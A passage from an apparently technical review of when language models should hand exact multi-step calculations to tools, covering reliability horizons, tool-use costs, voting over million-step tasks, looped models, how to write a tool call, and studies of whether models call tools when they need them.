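A horizon measured at 50% is of little use to somebody who needs to be right nearly every time. The curve that Guo and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's results on the permutation puzzle, derived earlier, gives the horizon for any target. If α is the required probability of a correct answer, then

d* = −20 + √(400 + 2000 ln(1/α))

The last column of the table applies the same formula to an imaginary model that makes a tenth as many errors at every step.

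| Required reliability | GPT-4o's horizon in steps | Horizon with a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.3 | 99 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 30 |
| 95% | 2.4 | 18 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The horizon shrinks this fast because the first few steps matter most at strict accuracy targets, and GPT-4o's fitted error rate starts at about 2% per step. A 99% target therefore allows only about half a step. Even the imaginary model, whose accuracy falls to 50% after about a hundred steps, can do only four steps at 99%.

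These numbers illustrate the general pattern but shouldn't be used as settings for a current system, because they come from an upper bound fitted to one older model's results on one puzzle. The low end is an extrapolation, since the shallowest band for which Guo and colleagues report accuracy pools depths of 1 to 10, and no puzzle has a depth of half a step.

The required reliability also depends on how many answers a task needs. A report with ten separate calculations, each 95% reliable, will have all ten right about 60% of the time. If each is 99% reliable, that rises to 90%. Where a single wrong state is dangerous, Guo and colleagues recommend checking exact multi-step reasoning with a tool at essentially any depth.

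### How reliable the tool route is

Using a tool gives the right answer only if the model chooses a working method, writes the call correctly and reads the result correctly. Multiplying the probabilities of these three steps gives a rough estimate of the chance of a right answer. If each is 98%, the answer is right about 94% of the time, even if the interpreter never makes an error.

Calling a tool can also lower accuracy. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, call this loss the "tool-use tax". They separated the effects of formatting the prompt, following the calling protocol and running the tool. When the problems contained distracting text, the gain from running the tool often did not offset the loss from the protocol.

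Wu, Lee and colleagues directly measured how web search can harm the answers of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B. Of 150 questions that the model already answered well, 48 got worse answers when it had to search. Of the 350 that it answered less well, 154 improved. A code interpreter should do less harm, because a program's output is less noisy than search results. But it can still make answers worse on short calculations, where the model would have been right anyway and the call only adds opportunities for mistakes.

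The test that measures a model's horizon can also estimate the accuracy of each route, if the developer runs both on the same problems. A hundred problems at each depth are enough to detect a large difference, but not a small one. If a route's true accuracy is 94%, its score on a hundred problems has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. Showing that a route is at least 99% reliable takes about 300 problems in a row without a failure.

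### Where the two routes cross

According to the fitted GPT-4o curve, delegating to a tool is more accurate than unaided reasoning from about three steps if delegation gives the right answer 94% of the time, and from about seven steps if it does so only 85% of the time. These estimates have all the weaknesses of the curve, but they show that a less accurate tool moves the crossover by only a few steps, because unaided accuracy falls so quickly.

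The crossover is the depth at which the tool route and unaided reasoning are equally accurate. If the tool route costs more, delegation becomes worthwhile at a slightly greater depth, and how much greater depends on the value of a right answer. The next table is for a tool route assumed to be 94% reliable at every depth and to cost one cent more per problem.

| Depth | Unaided accuracy on the curve | Gain from the tool | Least value of a right answer that justifies the call |
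|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.9% | −1.9 points | None |
| 4 | 91.6% | +2.4 points | 41 cents |
| 8 | 82.5% | +11.5 points | 9 cents |
| 15 | 66.2% | +27.8 points | 4 cents |
| 30 | 35.0% | +59.0 points | 2 cents |

When a calculation takes four steps, a tool call is worthwhile for an invoice but probably not for a casual question. At fifteen or more steps, it is worthwhile for almost any answer that somebody needs.

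### Tong and colleagues' decision model

Tong and colleagues give a formal version of the accuracy part of this rule, for the choice between running a program and having the model work through the same program in text. Let C be the event that the program gives the right answer when the interpreter runs it. Let e be the chance that the model gets the wrong answer by simulating such a correct program, and r the chance that it gets the right answer even though running the program would not. Running the program is then more accurate when

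Pr(C) × e > Pr(not C) × r

The left side is the number of problems solved only by execution, where the program was right but the model made a mistake following it. The right side is the number solved only by the model, where the program was wrong or crashed.

On Tong and colleagues' benchmark, the left side was 33.1% and the right side 1.6%. Since 48.8% of the programs were correct, the models misread about 68% of their correct programs (e) and rescued about 3% of the faulty ones (r). Tong and colleagues treat the 1.6% as an upper limit on rescues, because a model may sometimes ignore its program and solve the problem directly.

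The inequality also shows when execution would be less accurate. Suppose the program is right 94% of the time, the model makes a mistake in following a correct program only 2% of the time, and it still reaches the right answer for half of the faulty programs. The left side is then 1.9% and the right side 3%, so the model does slightly better by working through the program without the tool. This requires a short computation and a model that is good at noticing when its code is wrong.

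Their interpreter's output was the final answer, but an ordinary assistant reads the output and can reject it, so it may keep some of the rescues while still running the code. The inequality also leaves out the resources each option uses, which matter when the two sides are close.

### What each route costs

On the permutation puzzle, the tool route was cheaper as well as more accurate. These are the averages per puzzle that Guo and colleagues report:

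| Model | Chain of thought | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,847 tokens, 12.3 seconds | 312 tokens, 3.1 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2,134 tokens, 14.7 seconds | 341 tokens, 3.4 seconds |

Delegating saves the most tokens when a ready-made solver is available, because the model writes only a short call. When the model has to write and debug its own program, the saving is smaller and can disappear. In Koplow and colleagues' tests with 31 known terms, total token use rose by up to about 35% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which often needed several calls, but often fell for the 30-billion-parameter models. Each call adds tokens by sending the whole conversation back to the model as input, but running the code also replaces a long calculation in text. The sandbox took less than a second, so nearly all the waiting time came from the model. Koplow and colleagues add that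 model companies charge much less for input they have recently processed, so using the tool is probably cheaper even when it takes more tokens.

Tools use tokens in ways that are easy to overlook. The host sends the description of every available tool with each turn, and *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) uses a rule of thumb of 200 to 500 tokens per tool. This is trivial for a single interpreter, but it comes to about 1.4 million tokens for an assistant with 120 tools over a 30-turn conversation. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a free tool still costs money, because its results go back into the model's input and lead to further turns.

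The net effect on cost can go in opposite directions on different systems. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) compared the cost of software repair tasks for coding agents that could act only by running code with the cost for the same agents using their usual tools. The restriction cut the Codex agent's cost by about 20%. The Claude agent's cost was about 14% higher under the restriction, but that difference was not statistically significant. Developers therefore have to measure cost on their own system.

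According to *TIDE-Bench* (2026), Python can shorten a model's work on harder mathematics problems by replacing part of the written reasoning with a short program and its output, but it doesn't necessarily improve the final answer. Under the rule above, the shorter work is still a reason to delegate.

### Why the horizon is not a switching point

A system should call the solver even at depths below the horizon, because in Guo and colleagues' results the solver beat the chain of thought in every band of depth they measured, including the shallowest. They therefore describe the horizon as a "reliability diagnostic, not a crossover point". A system that waited until GPT-4o's horizon of 22 steps to call the solver would get almost half of the problems just below that depth wrong, and would save nothing by waiting.

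Unaided reasoning can be the better choice at shallow depths only if the tool route makes errors or uses more resources. GPT-4o's solver route does have interface errors, and on the fitted curve it becomes more accurate than unaided reasoning at about three steps. Results grouped over depths 1 to 10 don't show this crossover because the band is too wide.

The token counts allow a rough estimate of the depth at which the solver starts to use fewer tokens than unaided reasoning. The test puzzles have an average depth of about 28 swaps, so GPT-4o wrote about 65 tokens per swap when it worked unaided. The solver route took 312 tokens, equivalent to about five swaps. This assumes that answer length is proportional to depth, and longer solutions also take more tokens to copy out. Even so, both estimates put the switching point for this model and puzzle between three and five steps, far below the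 horizon.

Delegating all exact computation is usually the better default for a system that can't tell in advance how many steps a request needs. On the fitted curve, using a tool that is 94% reliable lowers accuracy by four points on one-step problems and raises it by 59 points on thirty-step problems. If requests were only of these two kinds, delegating them all would give more right answers unless over 93% were one-step problems.

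### When to keep the work in the model

Open-ended writing and judgement don't require a model to track an exact state. A program can't decide whether a condolence letter is kind, for example, though it can count the words. Tong and colleagues tested only problems with answers that a program can check, and they warn that results may differ for open-ended, ambiguous or loosely specified tasks.

Approximate answers rarely need a tool either. If someone asks roughly how long savings take to double at 5% interest, the model can use the usual rule of thumb, dividing 72 by the rate, and answer "about fourteen years". A mistake in the second decimal place would do no harm. If the answer is going into a contract, the model needs to calculate it with a program.

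For short chains of two or three steps, such as those in most school word problems, writing out the steps is usually enough, because there are few errors for a tool to prevent and using one may slightly reduce accuracy. The exception is an answer that has to be right at least 99% of the time, because even a few unaided steps may introduce too much error.

The hardest cases are those where most of the work is formulating the problem. A hospital manager might ask how many nurses a ward needs next winter. An optimisation solver can find the cheapest rota in seconds, but the result depends on the expected number of patients, which rules about shifts are firm, and how much a shortage matters. If the model gets any of these wrong, the solver returns an exact answer to a different problem from the manager's.

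Setup errors lower accuracy with or without a tool, and they shrink the gain from delegation. Suppose a model sets up a problem correctly 60% of the time and then gets the calculation right 90% of the time unaided. Perfect execution would raise its accuracy from 54% to 60%. The calculation may still be worth delegating, especially if the call adds little overhead, but most of the model's errors come from the 40% of cases where the setup is wrong. Asking the user about assumptions, or having a second person review the setup, would correct far more of them than a better tool would.

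## Choosing where the work goes and writing the call

A developer can move an exact computation out of the model's own reasoning by sending it to an existing solver, to a program the model writes, or to many short model calls whose answers the system combines by voting. These options differ mainly in who supplies the algorithm, which also determines where mistakes can enter.

| Destination | Who supplies the algorithm | What the model writes | Where errors enter |
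|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made solver | The solver's developers | The problem, in the solver's format | Translating the problem, copying data, reading the result |
| Program | The model | The method and the data | A wrong or slow method, a bug, copying data, reading the result |
| Short calls with voting | Whoever splits the task into steps | One step per call | A bad split, or a step that the model usually gets wrong |

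### Solvers and programs

Ready-made solvers exist for several broad types of problems. Search programs find routes and schedules. Logic solvers find values that satisfy a list of conditions. Planners find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Computer algebra systems rearrange and solve equations exactly.

A solver is the better choice when finding the answer takes a large search. Suppose 60 wedding guests have to sit at ten tables, and certain guests must sit together or apart. A program that tries every arrangement would take far too long, while a logic solver can rule out huge numbers of arrangements at once. The solver can also prove that the conditions contradict each other, whereas a model's failure to find a seating plan doesn't prove that none exists. The model still has to translate the conditions into the solver's format, and if it leaves one out,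 the solver may return a plan that violates that condition.

A program suits problems whose rules can be stated but that have no existing solver, such as the running example, a loan with unusual rounding or a board game with house rules. The model then has to supply both the method and the data, and it can choose a bad method, as GPT-4o did on the largest River Crossing puzzle.

A program can also call a solver, and it is safer to give the solver the problem in the form closest to the user's own, so that it does the derivation too. In an example from *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025), a small model trained to use an interpreter had to find the largest possible real part of (75 + 117i)z + (96 + 144i)/z, where z is a complex number of size 4. The model worked out in text that the real part is 324 cos θ − 432 sin θ and recalled the formula for the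 maximum. It then loaded SymPy, a Python algebra library, only to compute √(324² + 432²) = 540. The answer is right, but SymPy did the easiest part. If the model had got a coefficient wrong, SymPy would have returned an exact but wrong answer.

Neither kind of tool helps much when the hard part is understanding the problem. Bai and colleagues found large gains from code on algebra, number theory and combinatorics, but very small gains on geometry, where success depends mostly on setting up the figure correctly.

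Some tasks mix reading with exact bookkeeping. Suppose forty emails amend an order, and somebody needs the final version. The model can turn each email into a structured change, such as "add 3 of item 12", and a program can apply the changes in sequence. The model then has forty short, nearly independent reading tasks, and only the program keeps track of the order. This stops working if the model can't interpret an email without knowing what the order contains at that point. Each step then needs both the model and the current order, and voting becomes worth considering.

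### Voting on a million moves

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* is the strongest evidence that a system can complete a long sequence of steps without having a tool carry them out. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant, an IT company, and the University of Texas at Austin built a system called MAKER that used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made no mistakes.

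Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, made a single move in the puzzle. The prompt gave the rules, the previous move, the position of all 20 disks and a short strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model wrote the move and the resulting position, and the software copied that position into the next prompt. No prompt included any moves before the previous one.

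For each move, the system collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, counting answers as the same only if they matched exactly. To work out how reliable this is, Meyerson and colleagues assume that a call gives the right answer with probability p and that all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The first answer to lead by k votes wins. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image in which the wrong answer wins, and the winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The right answer therefore wins with probability

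1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

and the chance of getting all s moves right is this number raised to the power s. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives the following results when the target is at least a 95% chance of a flawless run:

| Error rate per call | Lead needed | Chance of a flawless run | Chance if the lead is one vote smaller | Average calls per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 99.9% | 35% | 3.0 |
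| 1% | 4 | 98.9% | 34% | 4.1 |
| 10% | 8 | 97.6% | 80% | 10 |

Voting scales well to long tasks because each extra vote in the required lead divides the error rate per move by p/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a call is correct. This factor is about a thousand when a call is wrong 0.1% of the time, so one more vote allows a task roughly a thousand times longer with about the same overall chance of failure. The total number of calls therefore grows only slightly faster than the number of moves.

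This holds only if each call makes very few moves. If a call makes m moves, all of them must be right for its vote to count, and the cost per move rises by a factor of about 1/p^(m−1), where p is the chance of getting a move right. With a 1% error rate per move, calls of 100 moves would cost 2.7 times as much per move as single-move calls, and calls of 1,000 moves about 23,000 times as much.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, some moves were much harder than others, and move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The right move took disk 2 from the top of one stack, but in some answers the model read that stack from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it. If the model had made this mistake more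 often than it gave the right answer, extra votes would have made the wrong result more certain.

To reduce such shared mistakes, the system discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Repairing badly formatted answers kept more votes but also left more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

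The run took more than three million calls. The shortest answer in the first round of voting was 256 tokens long, so the model must have written around 800 million tokens or more. The votes on one move can run in parallel, but each move must wait for the one before, so a live system would need about 12 days at one second per move. A program of about ten lines can print the same moves within seconds.

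Meyerson and colleagues concede that code could solve the puzzle, and say they chose it to test how far a model can carry out a long procedure. They also needed, in advance, a strategy that works for any even number of disks, a way to split the task into steps, an exact format for the state, and the right answers to a sample of moves, which they used to choose the model and the required lead in votes. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary of the research, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". In a small follow-up on multiplication, GPT-4.1 mini had to split the problem itself. With voting on the splits and on the partial answers, it multiplied five-digit numbers without error and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy, where a calculator would make no errors.

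The result shows that a system made of unreliable calls can still complete a long sequence of steps. But ordinary software ran the loop, stored the position between calls, checked the format and counted the votes, so the model never had to track the state through a long text. If a program can also do the individual step, there is little reason to vote on it. Voting makes more sense when each step requires reading or judgement, as with the emails, but the experiment didn't test that. Correct free-text answers also rarely match word for word, so the system would need a way to decide which answers agree.

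### Models that loop their own layers

A model can also gain depth internally. A *looped* model runs its stack of layers several times before it answers, feeding the output of each pass into the next. This gives it room for more dependent steps without more parameters or any written text.

Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) tested this in *SanSi* on a small model that chooses between given options instead of writing text. They built it from Ouro-1.4B, a 1.4-billion-parameter model pre-trained to loop, and ran its 24 layers up to eight times. In one task, the model reads a chain of statements about who tells the truth and must decide whether the last person does. For example, Omar is honest, Bert says Omar tells the truth, and Ben calls Bert a liar, so Ben is lying.

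In this test, a model could handle a given depth if it got at least 75% of questions right at that depth and at every smaller one. SanSi handled chains of 3 statements after one loop, 6 after two and 11 after four, although the chains in its training had at most 8. Qwen3.5-4B, a single-pass model with three times the parameters, handled chains of 3, or 5 after four times as much training. When tracking an object as five people swapped it, SanSi handled 2 changes of hands after one loop and 9 after eight.

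These figures count the links in a chain, which is more than its depth, because a network can combine links in pairs, as in a sum. Whether the last person tells the truth depends only on whether the number of "lies" is odd or even. The bar of 75% is also low, since guessing gets 50%. On chains of 9 to 16 statements, SanSi got 72.6% right after eight loops. On the longer swap problems, where guessing gets 20%, it got 63.7%. Both scores are far better than guessing, but they are much too unreliable for exact work.

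Eight loops take 7.7 times as much computing time as one. Running the model for more loops than it was trained with lowered its accuracy on the researchers' broader test suite, from 72.0% after eight loops to 70.1% after sixteen. Adding loops to an ordinary model of similar size didn't improve its accuracy, so the benefit of looping seems to depend on pre-training. A developer who uses a model through an API can't switch looping on. Even in a looped model, the running state stays in the network's internal numbers, where nobody can check it.

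Looping may be more useful alongside tools than in place of them. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, fine-tuned small looped and ordinary models on the same examples of tool use. The ordinary version of Llama-3.2-1B got 21.4% of test requests right, and a version modified to loop got 32.9%. Across the models tested, looping helped most on requests that needed several calls and less consistently on single calls. On NESTful, a benchmark in which later calls use the results of earlier ones, the looped Ouro-2.6B completed 37.1% of the tasks, slightly more than Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model three times its size. It still failed most of them, which is a good reason to put a chain of calls inside a program wherever possible.

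### Writing the call

A good call gives the program the starting state, the rule for each step and the stopping condition, and has it print only what the model needs. Suppose a loan of $2,000 charges 1% interest a month, rounded down to the cent, and adds a $25 fee when the borrower misses two payments in a row. The borrower pays $500, misses two months and then pays $500 again.

```
balance = 200000                       # starting state, in cents
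missed = 0
payments = [50000, 0, 0, 50000]
for paid in payments:                  # stop after the last payment
    balance += balance // 100          # interest, rounded down
    balance -= paid
    missed = missed + 1 if paid == 0 else 0
    if missed == 2:
        balance += 2500                # late fee
print(len(payments), balance)
```

The program prints 4 and 109130, so after four months the customer owes $1,091.30.

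The state has to include everything the later steps need, which here is the balance and the number of payments missed in a row. A program that kept only the balance could not apply the fee correctly. The state also has to be exact, so the program counts whole cents. Python's floating-point numbers are approximate, and 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004.

The rule has to cover every case that can come up. This program adds no second fee if the customer misses a third month. The contract may set a different rule, so the model has to check it before running the program.

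**The stopping condition needs an exact count or a clear test.** In the running example, counting the starting value 7 as the first value would stop the loop one step too early. A test such as "stop when the balance reaches zero" also needs a maximum number of steps. If the customer pays $20 a month on this loan, the payment exactly covers the interest, so the loop never ends.

A program should read long inputs from a file wherever the host allows it, because a model that types 300 payments into the code can miscopy any of them.

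The program's output should be short, because a long printout uses tokens and gives the model more to miscopy. A final value and a count of the steps are usually enough. If the user wants the whole sequence, such as every move in the Tower of Hanoi, the program can save it to a file that the user opens directly.

### One call or thirty

The program should contain the whole loop. Suppose the model makes an interface error in 2% of its calls, and the errors are independent and uncorrected. If it calls a calculator once for each step of the running example, all thirty calls succeed with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. A single call that runs the whole loop succeeds 98% of the time.

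| Calls in the chain | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 30 | 55% |

Voting could make the thirty-call chain more reliable. If the system repeats each call until one answer leads by two votes, the formula above gives a 98.8% chance of getting the whole chain right. The system would then need about 62 calls to match what a single call achieves.

The separate calls also use more input tokens, because the host resends the earlier conversation to the model each time. If each call and its result total 100 tokens, the model processes 46,500 tokens of earlier calls and results by the time it answers, compared with 100 for a single call.

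The 2% error rate per call is only an illustration, and strong models can do better. At that rate, the model that worked through the MD5 algorithm in 196 dependent tool calls would have had about a 2% chance of finishing correctly. But a lower error rate also makes a single call more reliable, so the loop still belongs inside the program.

Several calls make sense when the model must see one result before it can decide what to do next. For example, it may need to read the column names in an unfamiliar spreadsheet before it can write a program to process the rows. It should then process all the rows in one call.

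### Running, reading the result and revising

A model's ability affects how many rounds of running and revising code it needs. On the hidden-rule task of Koplow and colleagues, the smaller thinking model became more accurate when allowed more rounds, while the larger one often needed only a single call. A developer using a small model should therefore allow for several rounds and include them when comparing its cost with that of a larger model.

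Using many rounds does not indicate that an answer is right. Bai and colleagues examined 960 answers that their trained model gave to 60 problems from the AIME, a hard American high school math competition. Right answers contained 1.47 programs on average and wrong ones 2.11, probably because harder problems lead to both more attempts and more failures. In 39.4% of the right answers, at least one program crashed. In about a third of the right answers, even the last program crashed, so the model must have relied on its own reasoning or an earlier result.

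By contrast, in 36.0% of the wrong answers every program ran without an error. Bai and colleagues suggest that a clean run can mislead the model because it tends to accept the output and stop, whereas a crash forces it to recheck its work.

Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, looked for habits that go with good use of an interpreter. They gave three small models symbolic puzzles and had another model label the behaviour in each answer. Qwen3-8B solved 66.5% of the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B 36.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 10.3%. Qwen3-8B checked intermediate results, set subgoals and worked backwards from the goal in at least 96% of its answers. It revised a failed approach in 44% of its answers, compared with 9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The three models differ in many other ways,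 so this comparison can't show that the habits caused the higher score.

The researchers then tried to produce the improvement directly. They first made Qwen3-8B reason for longer before writing its program by replacing the marker that ends its thinking with a word such as "let" or "wait". Adding "let" twice raised accuracy on optimisation problems from 20.0% to 23.2% and on mathematics from 28.9% to 30.1%, but lowered it on search problems. Adding "wait" improved none of the six kinds of problem, and each word they tried lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's accuracy on most kinds.

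Training models on worked examples that showed the four habits raised the average score on three sets of competition problems from 44.7% to 49.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 52.8% for its coding version, but lowered it from 74.0% to 65.6% for Qwen3-8B. Teaching the habits may therefore help a weaker model and disrupt a stronger one that already has them. The safer choice for a developer is to let the model run, inspect and revise its code, since making it think longer first has given small and uneven gains.

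### When no tool is available

When the host offers no interpreter, or the user can't send the data to one, the model has to do the work in text. A few precautions make that more reliable.

The first option is to shorten the chain of steps. A formula can sometimes replace a loop, such as one that repeatedly applies the rule x → 3x + 1, and a strong model can often combine two easy steps into one. At an error rate of 1% per step, cutting thirty steps to fifteen raises the chance of a correct result from 74% to 86%, provided the longer steps are no harder to get right.

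The model should also restate the whole state at regular intervals. In the running example, it would write "after step 10, x = 539" and "after step 20, x = 677", so that the step number and current value always appear in recent text. Restating matters even more when the state has several parts, such as the balance and the missed payments. If the host can start a new conversation every ten steps with only the rule and the latest state, earlier mistakes can't make later ones more likely through self-conditioning.

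Next, the model should check the end result if there is an easy way to do so, such as substituting a solution back into an equation or comparing a finished timetable with the list of conditions. The thirtieth value in the running example has no such test, so the only check is to repeat the work, preferably in stretches. At a 1% error rate per step, a ten-step stretch is right about 90% of the time. If the host repeats each stretch in a fresh conversation until two runs agree, the whole calculation takes about 66 written steps instead of 30. A wrong value can then survive only if two runs arrive at the same wrong number. This is much less likely than a single mistake, though models do sometimes repeat an error, as they did in the votes on move 10,241.

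Finally, the model should state that nobody has verified the answer. A sentence like "I worked this out by hand in thirty steps and did not run a program" is enough, and the model can add the four-line loop so the user can run it.

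## Whether models choose well, and how they can be taught to

In most assistants, the model decides whether to call a tool, so how much accuracy the tool restores depends on whether the model calls it for the right questions. Models often choose badly. Some call a calculator for sums they could do in one line, while others attempt long calculations without the available calculator and get them wrong.

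### Need, gain and behaviour

Suppose a model with a code interpreter is asked for the thirtieth value in the running example. *Need* is whether the model would get it wrong unaided, and *gain* is whether the tool would correct the answer. A model that needs help does not gain if it writes 29 instead of 30 in its code and so gets another wrong answer. *Behaviour* is what the model does when free to choose. If the task is to apply the rule only once, most models can work out the answer, 50, by themselves, so a call is unnecessary.

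Measuring all three takes more than one run, so in *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on the same questions with no tool, with a tool they had to use, and with a tool they could use or ignore. The first two conditions show need and gain, and the third shows behaviour.

### Calculators on multiplication and word problems

One of their tests has 1,000 products of several numbers, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13. Another, GSM-Hard, has 1,319 school word problems whose small numbers were replaced with large ones, which makes the arithmetic hard but keeps the reasoning easy. In the table, a useful call is one that turns a wrong answer into a right one.

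| Model | Products: right with no tool / forced to call | Products: calls made / useful calls | GSM-Hard: right with no tool / forced to call | GSM-Hard: calls made / useful calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 100% | 66% / 1% | 72% / 75% | 29% / 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% / 100% | 61% / 10% | 66% / 64% | 31% / 4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 42% / 100% | 97% / 58% | 62% / 57% | 63% / 8% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 78% / 100% | 100% / 22% | 60% / 56% | 56% / 6% |
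| Gemma 3 27B | 42% / 100% | 100% / 58% | 59% / 55% | 94% / 8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 31% / 29% | 11% / 12% | 52% / 28% | 5% / 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 18% / 2% | 97% / 1% |

On the products, the first five models called the calculator far more often than they needed to, without losing accuracy. GPT-5.5 called it on two thirds of the questions and gained one percentage point. The calculator was free and ran locally, so the extra calls hardly matter, but the same habit with a paid search tool would be expensive.

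Mistral called the tool on 11% of the products, close to the best possible rate of 12%, but mostly on the wrong ones. When free to choose, it scored 29%, slightly less than with no tool. A developer who tracks only the call rate would miss this. On a third test, which asked for the squares of numbers with up to 40 digits, the calculator would have corrected 656 of Mistral's 1,000 answers, but the model failed to call it in 305 of those cases.

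Llama needed the calculator but did not benefit from it. It called the calculator for every multiplication and got none of them right, and when forced to call it, Llama got 166 problems wrong that it had solved unaided. Because Llama fails at using the tool, better decisions about when to call it could only reduce the damage.

Forcing the models to use the calculator lowered the GSM-Hard scores of six of the seven, and a call was useful on at most 8% of the problems. Most of the remaining errors must therefore come from something other than arithmetic, such as setting up the problem. The experiment may also have put the tool at a disadvantage, because the models had to choose the calculation before working through the problem and their answers could not exceed 512 tokens. The token limit probably lowered the unaided scores too.

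### Needless calls and missed calls

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define the need for a tool separately for each model, because a question that is hard for a small model may be easy for a large one. They gave each model ten attempts at each question without a tool, and counted it as needing the tool for that question if any attempt was wrong. Their 4,000 arithmetic questions range from 21 + 59 to chains of up to 39 one-digit numbers. They then offered the models a calculator and recorded whether the models called it.

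| Model | Needed it and called | Needed it but did not call | Called needlessly | No need and no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11.0% | 3.5% | 38.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.3% | 14.5% | 12.0% | 67.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5% | 30.1% | 8.4% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.2% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 32.9% |

The two middle columns show the mistakes, which make up between 26.5% and 54.0% of the questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76% of the questions where it needed it and on 45% of the others, so its choices followed need to some extent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 26% and 14%. Llama-3.2-3B was more likely to call the calculator when it didn't need it (31%) than when it did (25%).

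The total number of mistakes is a poor way to rank these models, because a needless calculator call wastes a fraction of a second, while a missed one may give the user a wrong answer. Qwen3-8B made mistakes on 41.7% of all questions, against 26.5% for Qwen3-4B, but it missed a needed call on only 3.5%, against 14.5% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-8B is therefore the safer choice for exact calculations.

The definition of need is also strict, because one wrong answer in repeated attempts is enough for a question to count as needing a tool. A model that gets a question right 93% of the time has only about a 48% chance of getting it right ten times in a row, so the model usually answers some of these questions correctly. When Cheng and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 5 to 15, the average share of arithmetic questions that needed a tool rose from 26% to 35%.

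A model can also overuse one tool and underuse another. On factual questions with a search tool, Qwen3-8B failed to search when it needed to on 17.9% of questions and searched needlessly on 13.2%. With the calculator, it made needless calls more often than it missed necessary ones. Developers therefore have to measure a model's errors separately for each tool.

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, found that larger commercial models also barely adjust their tool calls to a problem's difficulty. They classed a GSM8K word problem as simple if a model got it right in at least half of eight unaided attempts, and as complex otherwise. Six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 0.53 calls per simple problem and 0.58 per complex one. With tools available, their average accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on the simple problems and rose from 16.4%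 to 46.0% on the complex ones.

The sorting probably caused part of both changes. A lucky set of attempts can put a problem in the simple group, and the luck won't repeat in the next set. GPT-5.2's accuracy on simple problems fell by 4.3 points although it made only one call for every ten problems. If the calls alone caused that drop, more than 40% of them would have to have turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is hard to believe.

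A second experiment has less of this problem because Zeng and colleagues measured unaided accuracy with 1,024 attempts per problem. Access to a tool helped Qwen3-8B on problems it solved unaided less than about 80% of the time, and hurt it on easier ones. The model still averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems it nearly always solved unaided, and it often made no call on those it nearly always got wrong.

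### What a probe can read before the model answers

As a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether the model needs a tool. Researchers choose the weights using examples with known answers. If the probe then works on new examples, the numbers contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

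Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, trained such a probe for each of six models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has tasks at three levels of difficulty that require a large calculation, an obscure fact or a procedure with many steps. They labeled each task by having the model attempt it without a tool. The probe read the numbers at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Given one new task that needed a tool and one that didn't, it ranked the two correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model.

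The probes could be recognising questions that look difficult, since a request to trace twenty rounds of an algorithm looks very different from one to run print(2+3). That can't be the whole explanation, because the probes still ranked 83% to 91% of pairs correctly within the medium level alone. But the medium level includes many types of task, so the probes may partly learn which types a model tends to fail.

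Cheng and colleagues trained two probes for each model, one to predict whether the model needed a tool and the other to predict whether it would call one. The call probe worked at most positions in the network. They cite a similar finding in *Therefore I Am. I Think* by Esakkiraja and others (2026). The need probe worked well on arithmetic but less well on factual questions, whose wording gives little sign of how hard they are.

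To test whether the signal that the call probe detects affects the decision, the researchers shifted the network's activations forward or backward along the direction given by the probe's weights. On arithmetic, this reversed 94.5% to 100% of the wrong decisions made by Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The signal therefore contributes to the decision, or at least controls it when someone changes the signal. The need probe was not tested this way, so the evidence for it is only correlational.

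#### Knowing and doing

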